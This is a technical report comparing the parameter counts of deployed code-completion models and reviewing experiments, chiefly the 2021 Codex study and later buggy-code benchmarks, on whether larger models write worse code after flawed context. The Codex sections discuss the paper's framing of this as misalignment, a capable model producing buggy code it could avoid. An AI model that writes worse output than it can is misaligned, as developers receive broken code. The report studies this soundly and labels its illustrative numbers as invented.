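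| Product and model | As of | Parameters | Base model | Distillation from a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, original | 2021 | Not published | A production version of Codex | None described |
| Copilot, custom completion model | Oct 2025 | Not published | Not named | None described |
| Copilot, next edit model | Nov 2025 | Not published | Not named | Yes |
| Copilot, unified model | Dec 2026 | Not published | Not named | For part of the data |
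| JetBrains, local model | 2024 | 100 million | JetBrains' own | Rejected, no gain in quality |
| JetBrains, Mellum | 2025 | 4 billion | JetBrains' own | None described |
| Zed, Zeta2 | Mar 2026 | 8 billion | Seed-Coder-8B | Yes, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Cursor, Tab | 2025 | Not published | Not named | None described |

### Copilot's models

Copilot began in 2021 with Codex. Chen and colleagues tested Codex models with up to 12 billion parameters, but they wrote that a distinct production version, whose size they did not give, powered Copilot. Their results on buggy prompts therefore come from related models, not necessarily the one that developers used in Copilot.

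In October 2025 GitHub described a newer custom model for completion. It had further trained a base model, which it didn't name, on code from nearly 10 million repositories in more than 600 programming languages, then post-trained it to fill gaps without overwriting the surrounding code. The new model produced three times as many tokens per second as its predecessor, with 35% lower latency. Those gains could come from a smaller model, newer chips or better serving software.

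Copilot's next edit suggestions came from a separate model, which GitHub launched in February 2025. GitHub says general-purpose models hadn't worked for this task because small ones made poor suggestions and large ones, though accurate, were too slow. For the November 2025 release, the team used data distilled from larger models "to train a smaller one without losing quality". This is the most direct evidence that any Copilot model is small. But GitHub doesn't name the larger models or give their sizes, so "smaller" could mean 3 billion parameters or 30 billion.

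In 2026 Microsoft replaced the separate models with one. VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) introduced it in September as a "3-in-1" model for completions, nearby edits and distant edits. Paid Copilot users could use it in VS Code by 1 December, according to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026).

The full technical account, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, describes the training data, the experiments and the number of training runs, but doesn't give a parameter count or name the base model. Microsoft's teams describe a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with a tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) called o200k_base. OpenAI published this tokenizer in 2024, and models of any size can use it, so its use suggests a link to OpenAI's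 models but doesn't show which model Microsoft started from. The response times from the load test can't be used to work out the model's size either, because the teams didn't name the chips.

### JetBrains' local and cloud models

JetBrains runs one kind of completion model on the developer's machine and another in the cloud. The local model for Python has 100 million parameters, and Semenkin and colleagues compensated for its small size by limiting its task. They removed comments from the training data so that the model wouldn't use capacity on English. They also let the tokenizer merge common phrases such as `for i in range(` into single tokens, so the model needs fewer predictions per line. The model receives the file's path and the code above the cursor but not the code below it, and it generates at most one line.

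The editor then discards suggestions that refer to undefined names, have mismatched types or pass the wrong number of arguments. This filter removes only 1% of the valuable suggestions. It makes a weak model look better than it is, but it wouldn't catch a copied off-by-one error, because `range(len(refunds) - 1)` is valid code.

JetBrains (2024) launched Mellum, a cloud model that it deliberately made smaller to reduce latency. According to Pavlichenko and colleagues, JetBrains trained the 4-billion-parameter model from scratch rather than adapting an open one, partly because several popular open models restrict commercial use. When they wrote, the production version had been trained on 3 trillion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the publicly downloadable version.

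Mellum, the cloud model, is about 40 times the size of the local models, but the difference in use is smaller than one might expect. Python developers accepted 34% of the cloud suggestions they saw and 26% of the local ones. In Java the rate was 34% for both, and in Go it was 38% for the cloud model and 42% for the local one. Acceptance rates somewhat overstate the local model's relative usefulness, because short, filtered suggestions are easier to accept. Completion of any kind produced 39% of Python code with the cloud model and 25% with the local one. JetBrains didn't assign developers to the two at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between developers who pay for cloud completion and those who don't.

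It is less clear which model JetBrains now runs for completion. In June 2026 the company released Mellum2, a mixture-of-experts model with 12 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token. But JetBrains' *Introducing Mellum2* (2026) promotes it mainly for jobs inside larger AI systems, such as choosing tools and summarising documents, and its closest reference to completion is "high-throughput coding features". JetBrains' *Mellum2 Goes Open Source* (2026) describes completion as Mellum's starting point. The catalogue LLM Reference's *Mellum 2 Models by JetBrains* lists a successor, Mellum2.1, with release dates in October and November 2026 and the same parameter counts as Mellum2.

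JetBrains' 2026.1 documentation for companies that host their own tools still lists JetBrains Mellum as an option for completion, but doesn't make clear which generation. If Mellum2 is now used for completion, the cloud model would have tripled in total size while its active parameters fell by more than a third. Whether to count that as growth depends on whether total or active parameters matter for error copying.

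### Zed, Codestral and Cursor

Zed's model, Zeta, suggests next edits by rewriting a stretch of code around the cursor. The current generation, Zeta2, became the default in March 2026. Its base model is Seed-Coder-8B, an open model from ByteDance, according to Zed's *How We Developed Zeta2*. Zed had previously used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It trained both on the same data and ran them side by side for about a month, and developers accepted roughly 1% more of Seed-Coder's suggestions. Zed's *Zeta2.1* update in May brought a new prompt format and faster predictions.

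Users don't always run their editor's default model. Zed's *Choose Your Edit Prediction Provider* (2026) lists several alternatives to Zeta, including Copilot's next edit suggestions, Codestral from the French company Mistral, and models that developers run themselves through the program Ollama. Pavlichenko and colleagues give Codestral's size as 22 billion parameters. At about 17 ms per billion parameters on one H100, a model this size would take around 370 ms for a short completion with an empty cache. That is slow but usable, so a model can be nearly three times the size of Zeta2 and still work for inline completion.

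Tab, the suggestion feature in the AI code editor Cursor, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They don't state the model's size or what base model it uses. Pavlichenko and colleagues also class Cursor's models as closed.

Cursor probably uses a small model because it handles so many requests. On the same assumptions as the earlier cost estimate, prefill for these requests would cost about $7 million a year with a 7-billion-parameter model and about $68 million with a 70-billion-parameter model, before any savings from caching. That gives Cursor a strong reason to avoid the larger model, but the cost isn't high enough to rule it out.

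### How a small model can match a larger one

A completion model only has to write a few plausible lines and stop. It doesn't have to hold a conversation, plan a project or explain its answer. Vendors can therefore train a small model intensively for this task, and they can use a large model to produce the training examples.

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to reproduce the answers a large "teacher" model gives on many examples. The teacher can be slow because it produces these answers before the product ships. The student has to learn only one of the many kinds of answer the teacher can give.

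Zed has published the clearest account of this. With permission, it recorded cursor positions and recent edits from people working on open-source projects. It then gave each situation to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable general model from Anthropic, and had it predict the next edit. Zed trained Zeta2 on about 100,000 of these predictions rather than on what the developers wrote next. It compared Zeta2 with Sonnet on 5,000 examples, using three Sonnet answers for each because there is often more than one reasonable next edit.

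Developers accepted Zeta2's suggestions at a 30% higher rate than Zeta1's, according to Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*. The gain can't all be attributed to distillation, because Zed also changed the base model, gave it more context, and replaced a training set of around 500 examples. Distillation seems to have narrowed the gap with larger models, but Zed says Zeta2 "may not yet match the completion quality of some larger models".

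A student model also picks up its teacher's tendencies. Zed's teacher, Claude Sonnet, tended to tidy the code around the cursor and sometimes deleted what the developer had just typed because it looked like a mistake. Zed rewrote the teacher's instructions so that it would treat the latest edits as intentional. A teacher that fixes nearby code might pass on fewer bugs, but a tool that keeps undoing the developer's edits is annoying to use, so vendors have a commercial reason to train models to leave those edits alone. Zed didn't measure how the change affected error copying.

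Semenkin and colleagues found that distillation didn't improve models as small as JetBrains' local ones, perhaps because a model with 100 million parameters is too small to learn more from a better teacher. Distillation plays a limited part in training Copilot's unified model. A frontier model wrote the target answers for about 16% of the final training mixture, counting repeated examples. About 11,000 more examples came from an earlier Microsoft model that combined completion with nearby edits. Microsoft's teams call this distillation too, but they don't indicate that the earlier model was larger.

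Training on the task itself probably matters more. After its initial training, Mellum wrote about 16 lines per suggestion, far more than the missing code called for. Post-training on realistic gaps cut this to 7 or 8 lines. By the end of post-training, the share of suggestions that exactly matched the missing code had risen from 17.6% to 42.7% on JetBrains' own benchmark. Among the open Qwen2.5-Coder models, the exact-match rate on the same benchmark fell as size went up:

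- 8.5% with 1.5 billion parameters
- 6.9% with 3 billion
- 3.2% with 7 billion

Pavlichenko and colleagues suspect that the larger models wrote longer suggestions and ran past the end of the block.

That comparison favours Mellum, because JetBrains built the benchmark with the same software that prepared Mellum's training data, and nobody had tuned the Qwen models for it. Although Mellum behaves better in an editor than larger models, some of them are better at programming. On HumanEval-Infilling, a public test that removes part of a short Python solution and runs the completed program, the final Mellum model scored 53.8%, while DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 5.7 billion parameters, scored 75.5%.

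GitHub reports that its custom completion model did better than one of OpenAI's general-purpose "mini" models on the same public test. The post names the OpenAI model as GPT-4.1-mini in the text but as GPT-4o-mini in the chart description. The result shows the value of specialised training, but not how many parameters it saves, because neither model's size is given.

Copilot's unified model is a cleaner test, because Microsoft kept training one model and further training doesn't add parameters. An early version filled multi-line gaps correctly in 53.9% of tasks on Microsoft's adaptation of HumanEval, and the released version did so in 82.3%. Partway through, the teams tried using the model for completion before training it specifically for that, and accepted suggestions fell by 22%. After completion training and some changes to the editor, it replaced the dedicated completion model with no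 significant loss in accepted suggestions.

### Parameter counts and ability

Today's completion models are small compared with the models that power chat assistants and agents, but not particularly small compared with the Codex models that Chen and colleagues tested, which ranged from 12 million to 12 billion parameters. JetBrains' local model is near the lower end of that range, but Mellum and Zeta2 are both larger than the second-largest Codex model, which had 2.5 billion parameters, and Codestral is nearly twice the size of the largest.

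Mellum and a Codex model of the same size would also differ greatly in ability, because recent models are trained on far more data. Chen and colleagues trained Codex on 100 billion tokens of code, starting from GPT-3 models already trained on about 300 billion tokens of general text. The downloadable version of Mellum was trained on 4 trillion tokens, about ten times that combined total.

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic of training at 6 operations per parameter per token, three times the figure for reading a prompt:

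**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

For the largest Codex model, this gives 6 × 12 billion × 400 billion, or about 2.9 × 10²². For Mellum, it gives 6 × 4 billion × 4 trillion, or about 9.6 × 10²². Mellum has a third of the parameters but took more than three times as much computation to train. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, took more computation than the largest Codex model, at about 5 × 10²².

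JetBrains' local models take much less compute to train than Mellum. According to JetBrains' *How We Trained a Model to Excel in Code Completion* (2025), a local model typically takes about a week to train on 8 H100s. Mellum's initial training took about two weeks on 128 or 256 H100s; JetBrains' accounts differ on the number.

Test scores measure a model's ability more directly than training computation does. In 2025, Pavlichenko and colleagues tested several open models on two public benchmarks, HumanEval-Infilling and SAFIM. In SAFIM, a model fills in missing blocks, conditions and function calls in code from after 2022.

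| Model | Released | Parameters | SAFIM | HumanEval-Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 2023 | 7 billion | 45.0% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 2023 | 5.7 billion | 59.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2024 | 1.5 billion | 45.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2024 | 3 billion | 54.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2024 | 7 billion | 52.8% | 63.7% |
| Mellum, base model | 2025 | 4 billion | 49.6% | 45.8% |
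| Seed-Coder | 2025 | 8 billion | 60.8% | 71.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2024 has less than half as many parameters as Code Llama, but equals it on one test and beats it by almost 10 points on the other. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters within the Qwen family changed the scores very little. Newer models don't reliably score higher either, since DeepSeek-Coder from 2023 still has the best score on HumanEval-Infilling. What the training data contains and how well it suits filling gaps evidently matter a great deal.

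None of these scores includes Codex, so we can't use them to determine exactly where a current model would fall in the 2021 experiment. But they make it risky to estimate Mellum's correctness gap by comparing its 4 billion parameters with the Codex model sizes. If buggy prompts hurt larger Codex models more because those models were better at picking up patterns, a well-trained model with 4 billion parameters might behave like a Codex model with far more than 12 billion. If the reason was tied to the number of parameters itself, Mellum would belong in the upper half of the range.

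### How good is the evidence that deployed models are small?

The evidence on model size is good for JetBrains and Zed because both have released model weights that anyone can inspect. JetBrains's model has 4 billion parameters and Zed's has 8 billion, well below the 70 billion of the largest Code Llama.

The evidence for Copilot is weaker. GitHub's account of its next edit model shows that the company chose a smaller model over larger ones for speed, and completion also has to be fast. The unified model is therefore probably smaller than a frontier model, but the account doesn't establish its size and describes a model that Microsoft has since replaced. The argument that Cursor Tab's model is also smaller than a frontier model is based entirely on speed and cost.

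Speed is also a poor guide to total size. A mixture-of-experts model can have hundreds of billions of parameters and still answer quickly, as did the 480-billion-parameter model that Thangarajah and colleagues timed. A fast response suggests only that a model has few active parameters or runs on plenty of hardware. Microsoft and Cursor could each be running a large mixture-of-experts model, and outsiders couldn't tell from the delay.

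## What did the Codex experiment find about flawed code and model size?

The claim that flawed code affects larger models more comes from one experiment in the 2021 Codex paper. Chen and colleagues placed three example functions ahead of each programming task and varied whether the examples contained bugs. Codex models wrote correct code less often after buggy examples, and the drop was greater for larger models. Larger models still solved more tasks than smaller ones after buggy examples. Whether small completion models are less "prone to copying errors" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to the drop in accuracy that buggy examples cause or to how often the model's code is wrong after them.

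### How the experiment worked

The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Chen and colleagues wrote them by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, including solutions to known problems. Each task gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a docstring, which describes what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 tests per task check the result.

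The experiment used 158 of these problems. For 30 of them, the first 30 in alphabetical order, the researchers wrote an extra solution with a subtle bug. They then gave the Codex models each of the 158 tasks with one of three kinds of context:

- three other problems with correct solutions
- three other problems with buggy solutions
- no examples

The researchers drew the examples at random from the 30 problems and never included the task itself. In some prompts, they added the comment "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" just before the task.

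A sample prompt in the paper includes this buggy function (its docstring is left out here):

```python
def anti_shuffle(s):
    return " ".join(["".join(sorted(list(s))) for i in s.split(" ")])
```

The function should sort the characters within each word and keep the words in order, so that "Hello World!!!" becomes "Hello !!!Wdlor". The code splits the text into words and calls each one `i`, but it sorts `s`, the whole text, once per word. Changing `list(s)` to `list(i)` fixes the bug.

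The task at the end of that prompt is to find the fewest changes that turn a list into a palindrome. The wrong letter in `anti_shuffle` has no obvious counterpart there, so a model can hardly copy it and can only write similarly careless code. The tests checked whether the new function worked, not whether it repeated a bug from the examples. The experiment is therefore evidence about how models imitate context in general, and only indirectly about error copying.

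### What happened to the pass rates

Chen and colleagues present the pass rates as curves, without a table of values, so the trends are clearer than the exact values. The correctness gap between clean and flawed context grew with model size. Instructing the model to write correct code helped a little, but most of the problem remained. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) note in *Inverse Scaling* that the number of correct solutions after buggy examples also kept rising with size.

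Codex did significantly worse on prompts without examples than on prompts with three correct examples. Correct examples therefore raise the pass rate, and the correctness gap includes that benefit as well as any harm from buggy examples. If larger models benefit more from correct examples, their gap could grow even if buggy examples hurt every model equally.

Clean code around the cursor may improve suggestions, and flawed code may make them worse. Both effects matter to developers. The gap between results with clean and flawed code widens as models get larger. This could mean that larger models gain more from good code, which is much less alarming than the other possibility, that they copy more bugs.

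### Why the paper called it misalignment

The researchers were looking for problems that would stay the same or get worse as models became more capable. They called this one misalignment. They informally defined a system as misaligned if it is "capable" of a task that people want it to do but "chooses" not to do it. The quotation marks are theirs, and they doubted that a model like Codex has intentions in any clear sense.

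The Codex paper also defines misalignment more formally. Suppose a model produces B when the user would prefer A. The model is misaligned if it can produce A and can also distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A capability counts even if it takes a better prompt or a small amount of further training to bring it out.

The experiment supports the first condition well, because Codex showed it was able to write better code when it followed correct examples. The evidence for the second is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little training would teach the model to detect an instruction to write correct code, and inferred from this that it could tell when a user wants working code, but they didn't report a test of that step. OpenAI's published dataset, *code-align-evals-data* (2021), contains a related test in which the model must name the line with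 the bug. That test would at least show whether a model can recognise the flaws it is continuing.

In a discussion of the paper under an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, one commenter also questioned the word itself, arguing that a text predictor is supposed to continue buggy code with buggy code, so the behaviour is intended. Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, replied that what matters is whether the model solves the user's problem, not what its developers trained it for. Shah's answer seems right for completion tools, since knowing that a broken loop was a good prediction doesn't help the developer who gets it.

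*Call for research on evaluating alignment* (2021), by Codex paper co-author Beth Barnes, asked others to run similar tests on more models and sizes. In response, a commenter raised a second objection, that users may want code to be short or clear as well as working, so failing on one quality doesn't prove that the model could have done better overall. Barnes agreed that the definition assumes all else is equal. The commenter thought the Codex example would probably survive the stricter standard, and it's hard to see what a user would gain from the bugs.

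### The forecast

Chen and colleagues predicted from the trend across model sizes that the problem would probably persist, and might get worse, with more data, more parameters and longer training.

Shah suggested a plausible mechanism for this, which is that larger models are better at picking up the correlation between earlier buggy code and later buggy code. The paper's measurements fit that idea. On code that the models had not trained on, the average prediction penalty fell smoothly as size increased, by about 26% for every tenfold increase in parameters. A better predictor should make more use of every clue in its context, including signs of a careless programmer.

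But the experiment varied only one of the three things in the forecast, the number of parameters. Every Codex model trained on 100 billion tokens of code, so the trend doesn't show what happens when a model of fixed size trains on more data or for longer. This matters because vendors have improved completion models largely through more training. Mellum is smaller than the largest Codex model, but it trained on about 4 trillion tokens, roughly forty times as many as in Codex's code training.

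The forecast also extends a single trend beyond the model sizes tested. McKenzie and colleagues found tasks on which performance got worse as models grew and then recovered in still larger ones, and one task on which it improved and then got worse. They concluded that the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in large ones.

Flaws in generated code didn't always increase with model size in the Codex paper. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to write code that creates encryption keys and checked it for clearly insecure settings. Models of every size tested often chose such settings, with no robust trend over a tenfold range of sizes. The prompts contained no insecure examples, so this test measured tendencies learned in training and doesn't contradict the main result.

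### Were the models imitating or just confused?

Buggy examples might lower a model's pass rate even if the model doesn't imitate them. If the examples are strange enough, they could leave the model unable to write good code in that context, as a page of garbled text might. By the paper's definition, the model would then be incompetent in that context rather than misaligned.

Chen and colleagues thought such confusion was unlikely to be a large factor. They argued that GitHub contains plenty of poor code, so the model's training data would have included buggy functions. They had also designed the bugs to resemble common ones, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, that still let the code compile and often run.

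This argument is reasonable but untested, and one of the paper's examples fits it badly. In the sample prompt, a function that should list prime numbers ends with `return x if is_prime(x)`. Python rejects that line because it has no `else`, and the function never defines `x` or `is_prime`, so any file containing it is visibly broken. Three flawed functions in a row are also probably rarer on GitHub than a single bug in a decent file.

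The added instruction doesn't settle whether the models were imitating, either. One might expect an imitating model to improve a great deal when asked for correct code, and these models improved only a little. But Codex was trained only to predict code and not to follow instructions, so a comment about bugs in the previous code might even have been a further sign that the file was bad.

A better control would use correct examples that are as odd as the buggy ones, such as functions with clumsy structure and strange names that still pass their tests. If pass rates fell just as far after these examples, confusion would explain the result, but if they fell only after real bugs, imitation would be the better explanation.

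Whether the model is confused by flawed code or imitating it matters a lot for predicting how better models will behave, even though the developer gets wrong code either way. Confusion would probably fade as models improve, since better models should be harder to confuse, but imitation could persist because it is part of what training rewards.

### How close is this to an editor?

The experiment used one family of models with similar training at every size, so little besides size differed between them. Because they were all Codex models, something peculiar to Codex or its training data could have produced the trend. The trend could also be specific to Python, since all the tasks were in that language.

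The experiment also differed from inline completion in ways that could make the effect in an editor weaker or stronger. It should be weaker because all three example functions in the experiment were flawed, whereas most functions in a working project presumably do their job. But each task also came with a docstring that stated exactly what the function should do, often with sample inputs and outputs. A developer in the middle of a file has often written no such description, so the model has to infer the purpose from the surrounding code. Flawed code probably has more influence without a description to contradict it.

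The examples also solved unrelated problems, whereas completion tools favour context that resembles the code at the cursor, which is more likely to contain a bug the model can copy exactly. Codex wrote whole functions from the top with no code below the cursor, while current completion models also use the code that follows. The size of the gap in this experiment is therefore not a reliable estimate for a product.

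### Four meanings of "most prone"

Let *C* be a model's pass rate after clean context and *F* its pass rate after flawed context. As an invented example, suppose a small model has *C* = 30% and *F* = 26%, while a large model has *C* = 70% and *F* = 55%. Suppose also that, after flawed context, 5% of the small model's completions and 12% of the large model's contain the specific error from the prompt.

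| Measure (invented numbers) | How to calculate it | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate after flawed context | 100% − *F* | 74% | 45% |
| Correctness gap | *C* − *F* | 4 points | 15 points |
| Relative loss | (*C* − *F*) ÷ *C* | 13% | 21% |
| Copying rate | Completions with the specific error ÷ all completions | 5% | 12% |

The small model fails 74 of every hundred tasks after flawed context and 70 after clean context. The large model fails 45 after flawed context and 30 after clean context, a net increase equal to a third of its failures after flawed context. On these figures, the large model is still the better choice for a messy codebase because it writes more working code, but it would also gain more from cleaning up the codebase first.

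The relative loss is the gap as a share of the clean pass rate. Here both measures rank the two models the same way, but they can disagree. If the small model passed 10% after clean context and 7% after flawed context, its gap would be only 3 points, but it would lose 30% of its successes, more than the large model's 21%. McKenzie and colleagues describe the Codex result as a worsening of "relative" performance, but they mean the gap in correctness between the two kinds of prompt. A growing gap doesn't establish that larger Codex models lost a larger share of their successes.

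The choice of measure has changed a ranking of models before. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested models on prompts with harmless changes, such as typos in a docstring or a renamed function. One of its measures is the share of tasks a model solves under every one of several such changes. Another is the drop from the normal pass rate, as a share of that rate. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports from the same comparison that, among models with 6 billion parameters, CodeGen did better than its rivals on the first measure and worse on the second. CodeGen solved more tasks with the original prompts, so it could lose a larger share of them and still solve more after the changes.

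Training can also improve one measure while worsening the other. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with altered wording. This usually reduced relative loss by around 4% to 6%, but it also usually reduced ordinary pass@1 by around 1% to 3%. A vendor could truthfully advertise such a model as more robust even though it wrote correct code slightly less often.

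Only the copying rate measures error copying directly, and it must be compared with how often the model writes the same error after clean context. If the large model does so in 1% of completions, the flawed context accounts for 11 percentage points of its 12% copying rate. The Codex experiment has no copying rate, and its gap is only a rough substitute.

If we take the Codex trend at face value and parameter count is what matters, a 100-million-parameter model like JetBrains' local one should have one of the smallest gaps on that substitute measure, and a frontier model a much larger one. That would contradict the idea that vendors' small, fast models are the most prone to copying errors. Small models still do worst on total failures.

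### Weak models have little to lose

A model that solves 2% of tasks after clean context can't have a correctness gap of more than 2 points, even if it fails every task after flawed context. This limit is called a floor effect. The smallest Codex model, with 12 million parameters, was in roughly this position. It solved 2.0% of the ordinary HumanEval tasks on a single attempt, equivalent to about three of the 158 tasks in the experiment. The largest solved 28.8%, or about 45.

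A floor effect can produce a gap that grows with model size even if flawed context affects all models equally. The table below uses the Codex paper's ordinary pass rates as a stand-in for pass rates with clean context, then applies two invented rules. Under the first, every model loses a fifth of its successes when the context is flawed. Under the second, flawed context halves every model's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). The last row is an invented stronger model.

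| Model | Pass rate before flawed context | Gap if it loses a fifth of its successes | Gap if its odds halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 million | 2.0% | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| Codex, 85 million | 8.2% | 1.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 2.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Codex, 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 4.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 5.8 points | 12.0 points |
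| Invented stronger model | 90.0% | 18.0 points | 8.2 points |

Under both rules, the gap widens steadily across the Codex range, although neither rule assumes that larger models are more sensitive to bugs. Under the second rule, larger models lose a smaller share of their successes, 42% for the largest Codex model against about 50% for the smallest. The widening gap alone therefore doesn't show that larger models imitate more, because the same curves could appear if all the models were equally sensitive to bugs and differed only in ability. Larger models may still imitate more, and Shah's explanation for why they would is sensible.

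The forecast is about stronger models, and the rules give different results for them. If every model loses the same share of its passes, the gap keeps growing as long as models improve. If the odds of passing halve, the gap peaks at about 17 points, when a model passes 59% of tasks after clean context. It then shrinks, because a model that is nearly certain of the right answer can lose some certainty and still be right.

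No Codex model came near that peak, but current models are well past it on short tasks. In *CodeAssay* (2026), seven models solved between 77.3% and 98.9% of 185 coding tasks. The tasks differ from those in the Codex experiment, and most of the models are much larger than those in completion tools, so these results can't be used to extend the Codex curve. But they show that the Codex experiment covered only the lower part of the range of ability that matters now.

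Floor effects are another reason not to predict a modern model's gap from its parameter count. A small model that solves most short tasks has plenty of room for its success rate to fall, so its gap could be wider than the Codex trend suggests. The gap could also be narrower if the model is good enough to write correct code despite the flawed context.

Chen and colleagues compared pass rates across all 158 tasks, easy and hard together. Comparing models only on tasks that all of them solve reliably after clean context could separate sensitivity to flawed code from coding ability, because each model would start near 100% and have the same amount to lose. These tasks would be easy, and there might be very few that the smallest models solve reliably. But if the gap between pass rates after clean and flawed context still grew with model size, that would be much stronger evidence that larger models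 imitate flawed code more.

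## What have later tests of buggy code found across model sizes?

Later tests don't settle whether flawed code harms larger models more. In the most direct test, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the gap in correctness between clean and buggy prompts grew with model size, as it had for Codex. But almost every completion failed when the prompt contained a bug, so the gap was close to each model's success rate on clean code. The studies best known for showing that models "replicate" bugs used prompts that didn't contain the bug in question, so they didn't test the effect of buggy prompts. In one, larger models wrote more old bugs but also more of the fixes, and in another, size made little difference.

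### Finishing a function that already has a bug

In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in separate example functions, and the tests checked only the new function. Dinh and colleagues put the bug in the function the model had to finish. Developers often use inline completion this way, partway through a function that nobody has run yet.

The researchers made their first test set, buggy-HumanEval, by flipping one operator at a time in the reference solutions to HumanEval problems, for example from `+` to `-` or from `<` to `>=`. They kept the flips that made a solution fail its tests, then cut the solution off at a line after the flipped operator. The model received the problem description and the flawed first part, and wrote the rest. For comparison, it also completed the same lines with the original operator. The set has 1,896 pairs of prompts from 107 problems. One problem supplied 180 of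 the pairs, so the researchers averaged the results within each problem before averaging across problems.

Dinh and colleagues' second set, buggy-FixEval, contains real mistakes from programming contests. Each of its 292 pairs consists of a program that the contest site rejected and a later one by the same person that the site accepted. The model received the first half of one program or the other. Dinh and colleagues used only pairs whose first halves differed by fewer than 20 character edits, so that the difference was probably a bug fix and not a rewrite.

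The tests covered two families of open models, CodeGen and InCoder, with 100 completions generated per prompt. The last column of the table shows the results when the unfinished code was removed and the models worked from the description alone. All pass rates are pass@1.

| Test set | Model | Clean code | Buggy code | Correctness gap | Relative loss | Unfinished code removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
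| buggy-HumanEval | CodeGen, 350 million | 43.0% | 0.7% | 42.3 points | 98% | 4.7% |
| buggy-HumanEval | CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 3.1% | 51.8 points | 94% | 9.3% |
| buggy-HumanEval | CodeGen, 16 billion | 68.9% | 4.4% | 64.5 points | 94% | 20.2% |
| buggy-HumanEval | InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 0.5% | 40.6 points | 99% | 3.9% |
| buggy-HumanEval | InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 1.0% | 49.6 points | 98% | 6.9% |
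| buggy-FixEval | CodeGen, 350 million | 27.6% | 2.4% | 25.2 points | 91% | 3.3% |
| buggy-FixEval | CodeGen, 2 billion | 37.8% | 4.3% | 33.5 points | 89% | 8.6% |
| buggy-FixEval | CodeGen, 16 billion | 49.4% | 8.0% | 41.4 points | 84% | 17.6% |
| buggy-FixEval | InCoder, 1 billion | 24.1% | 1.2% | 22.9 points | 95% | 2.9% |
| buggy-FixEval | InCoder, 6 billion | 32.3% | 1.8% | 30.5 points | 94% | 6.4% |

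The gap between pass rates after clean and buggy code widens with model size in both families and on both test sets. On buggy-HumanEval, it is 22 points wider for the largest CodeGen model than for the smallest. This supports the Codex trend less strongly than it appears to, because pass rates after buggy code are so close to zero that the gap nearly equals the clean pass rate. A model that does better on clean code will therefore almost always have a wider gap. But larger models lose a slightly smaller share of their clean pass rate.

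### Why nearly every completion failed

Here is a function in the style of buggy-HumanEval:

```python
def largest_refund(refunds):
    """Return the largest refund."""
    largest = refunds[0]
    for refund in refunds:
        if refund < largest:
            ▌
```

The comparison should be `>`. The obvious way to continue is `largest = refund` and then, after the loop, `return largest`. Neither line contains a mistake, but the function now returns the smallest refund. An inline completion can't change the `<`, so it has to work around it:

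```python
            continue
        largest = refund
    return largest
```

This version skips refunds smaller than the current largest and stores the others, which gives the right answer. Dinh and colleagues found a completion by the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model that used the same workaround on another problem. The model also did relatively well when the bug was on or near the last line of the prompt, perhaps because a workaround is easiest there.

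In 90% of the tasks, though, that model's most common completion was the same after the buggy code as after the clean code. In most of the other failures, it changed its completion but still didn't work around the bug. In one example, the flipped operator reversed a check for a negative bank balance. The model wrote different code than it did after the clean version, but the function still gave wrong answers.

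In the first kind of failure, the model carried on as if the code were correct, which is nearly the opposite of imitating the context. Error copying would mean flipping another operator in the new lines, and Dinh and colleagues didn't count how often that happened.

One test separated the bug in the prompt from the quality of the new code by taking completions written after the buggy code and attaching them to the clean code instead. On buggy-HumanEval, 40.8% of the 2-billion-parameter model's transplanted completions passed, compared with 54.9% of those it wrote for the clean code. For the 350-million-parameter model, the figures were 31.6% and 43.0%.

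So most of the gap came from the bug that was already there. Changes in the new code account for about 14 of the larger model's 52 points and 11 of the smaller model's 42. These figures slightly overstate the harm, because a successful workaround for the buggy code can fail when attached to the clean code. They are the nearest match to the Codex experiment, where the tests also measured only new code. The larger model loses slightly more points, but both models lose about 26% of their clean pass rate. Two models, each with no more than 2 billion parameters, are too few to establish a trend.

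The transplant barely helped on buggy-FixEval. Only 4.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's completions passed when attached to the clean code, compared with 4.3% with the buggy code. Real mistakes may have affected the model's completions more than flipped operators did. Or the completions may have failed for trivial reasons, such as using a variable name that appeared in only one of the two programs.

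### Would it be better to delete the buggy code?

All five models did better when the buggy unfinished code was removed than when it was kept. Keeping it lowered the scores of the three CodeGen models, from smallest to largest, by 4, 6 and 16 points on buggy-HumanEval and by 1, 4 and 10 points on buggy-FixEval.

This comparison supports the Codex trend better than the main one, because losses on buggy-FixEval also grow with model size as a share of what the models could do without the code, from 27% to 50% to 55%. On buggy-HumanEval, the share shows no steady trend. The comparison doesn't show that larger models imitate bugs more, since a strong model can avoid the bug when it starts from scratch but not when it continues the buggy code. It does suggest that developers benefit more from deleting a doubtful first attempt as the model improves.

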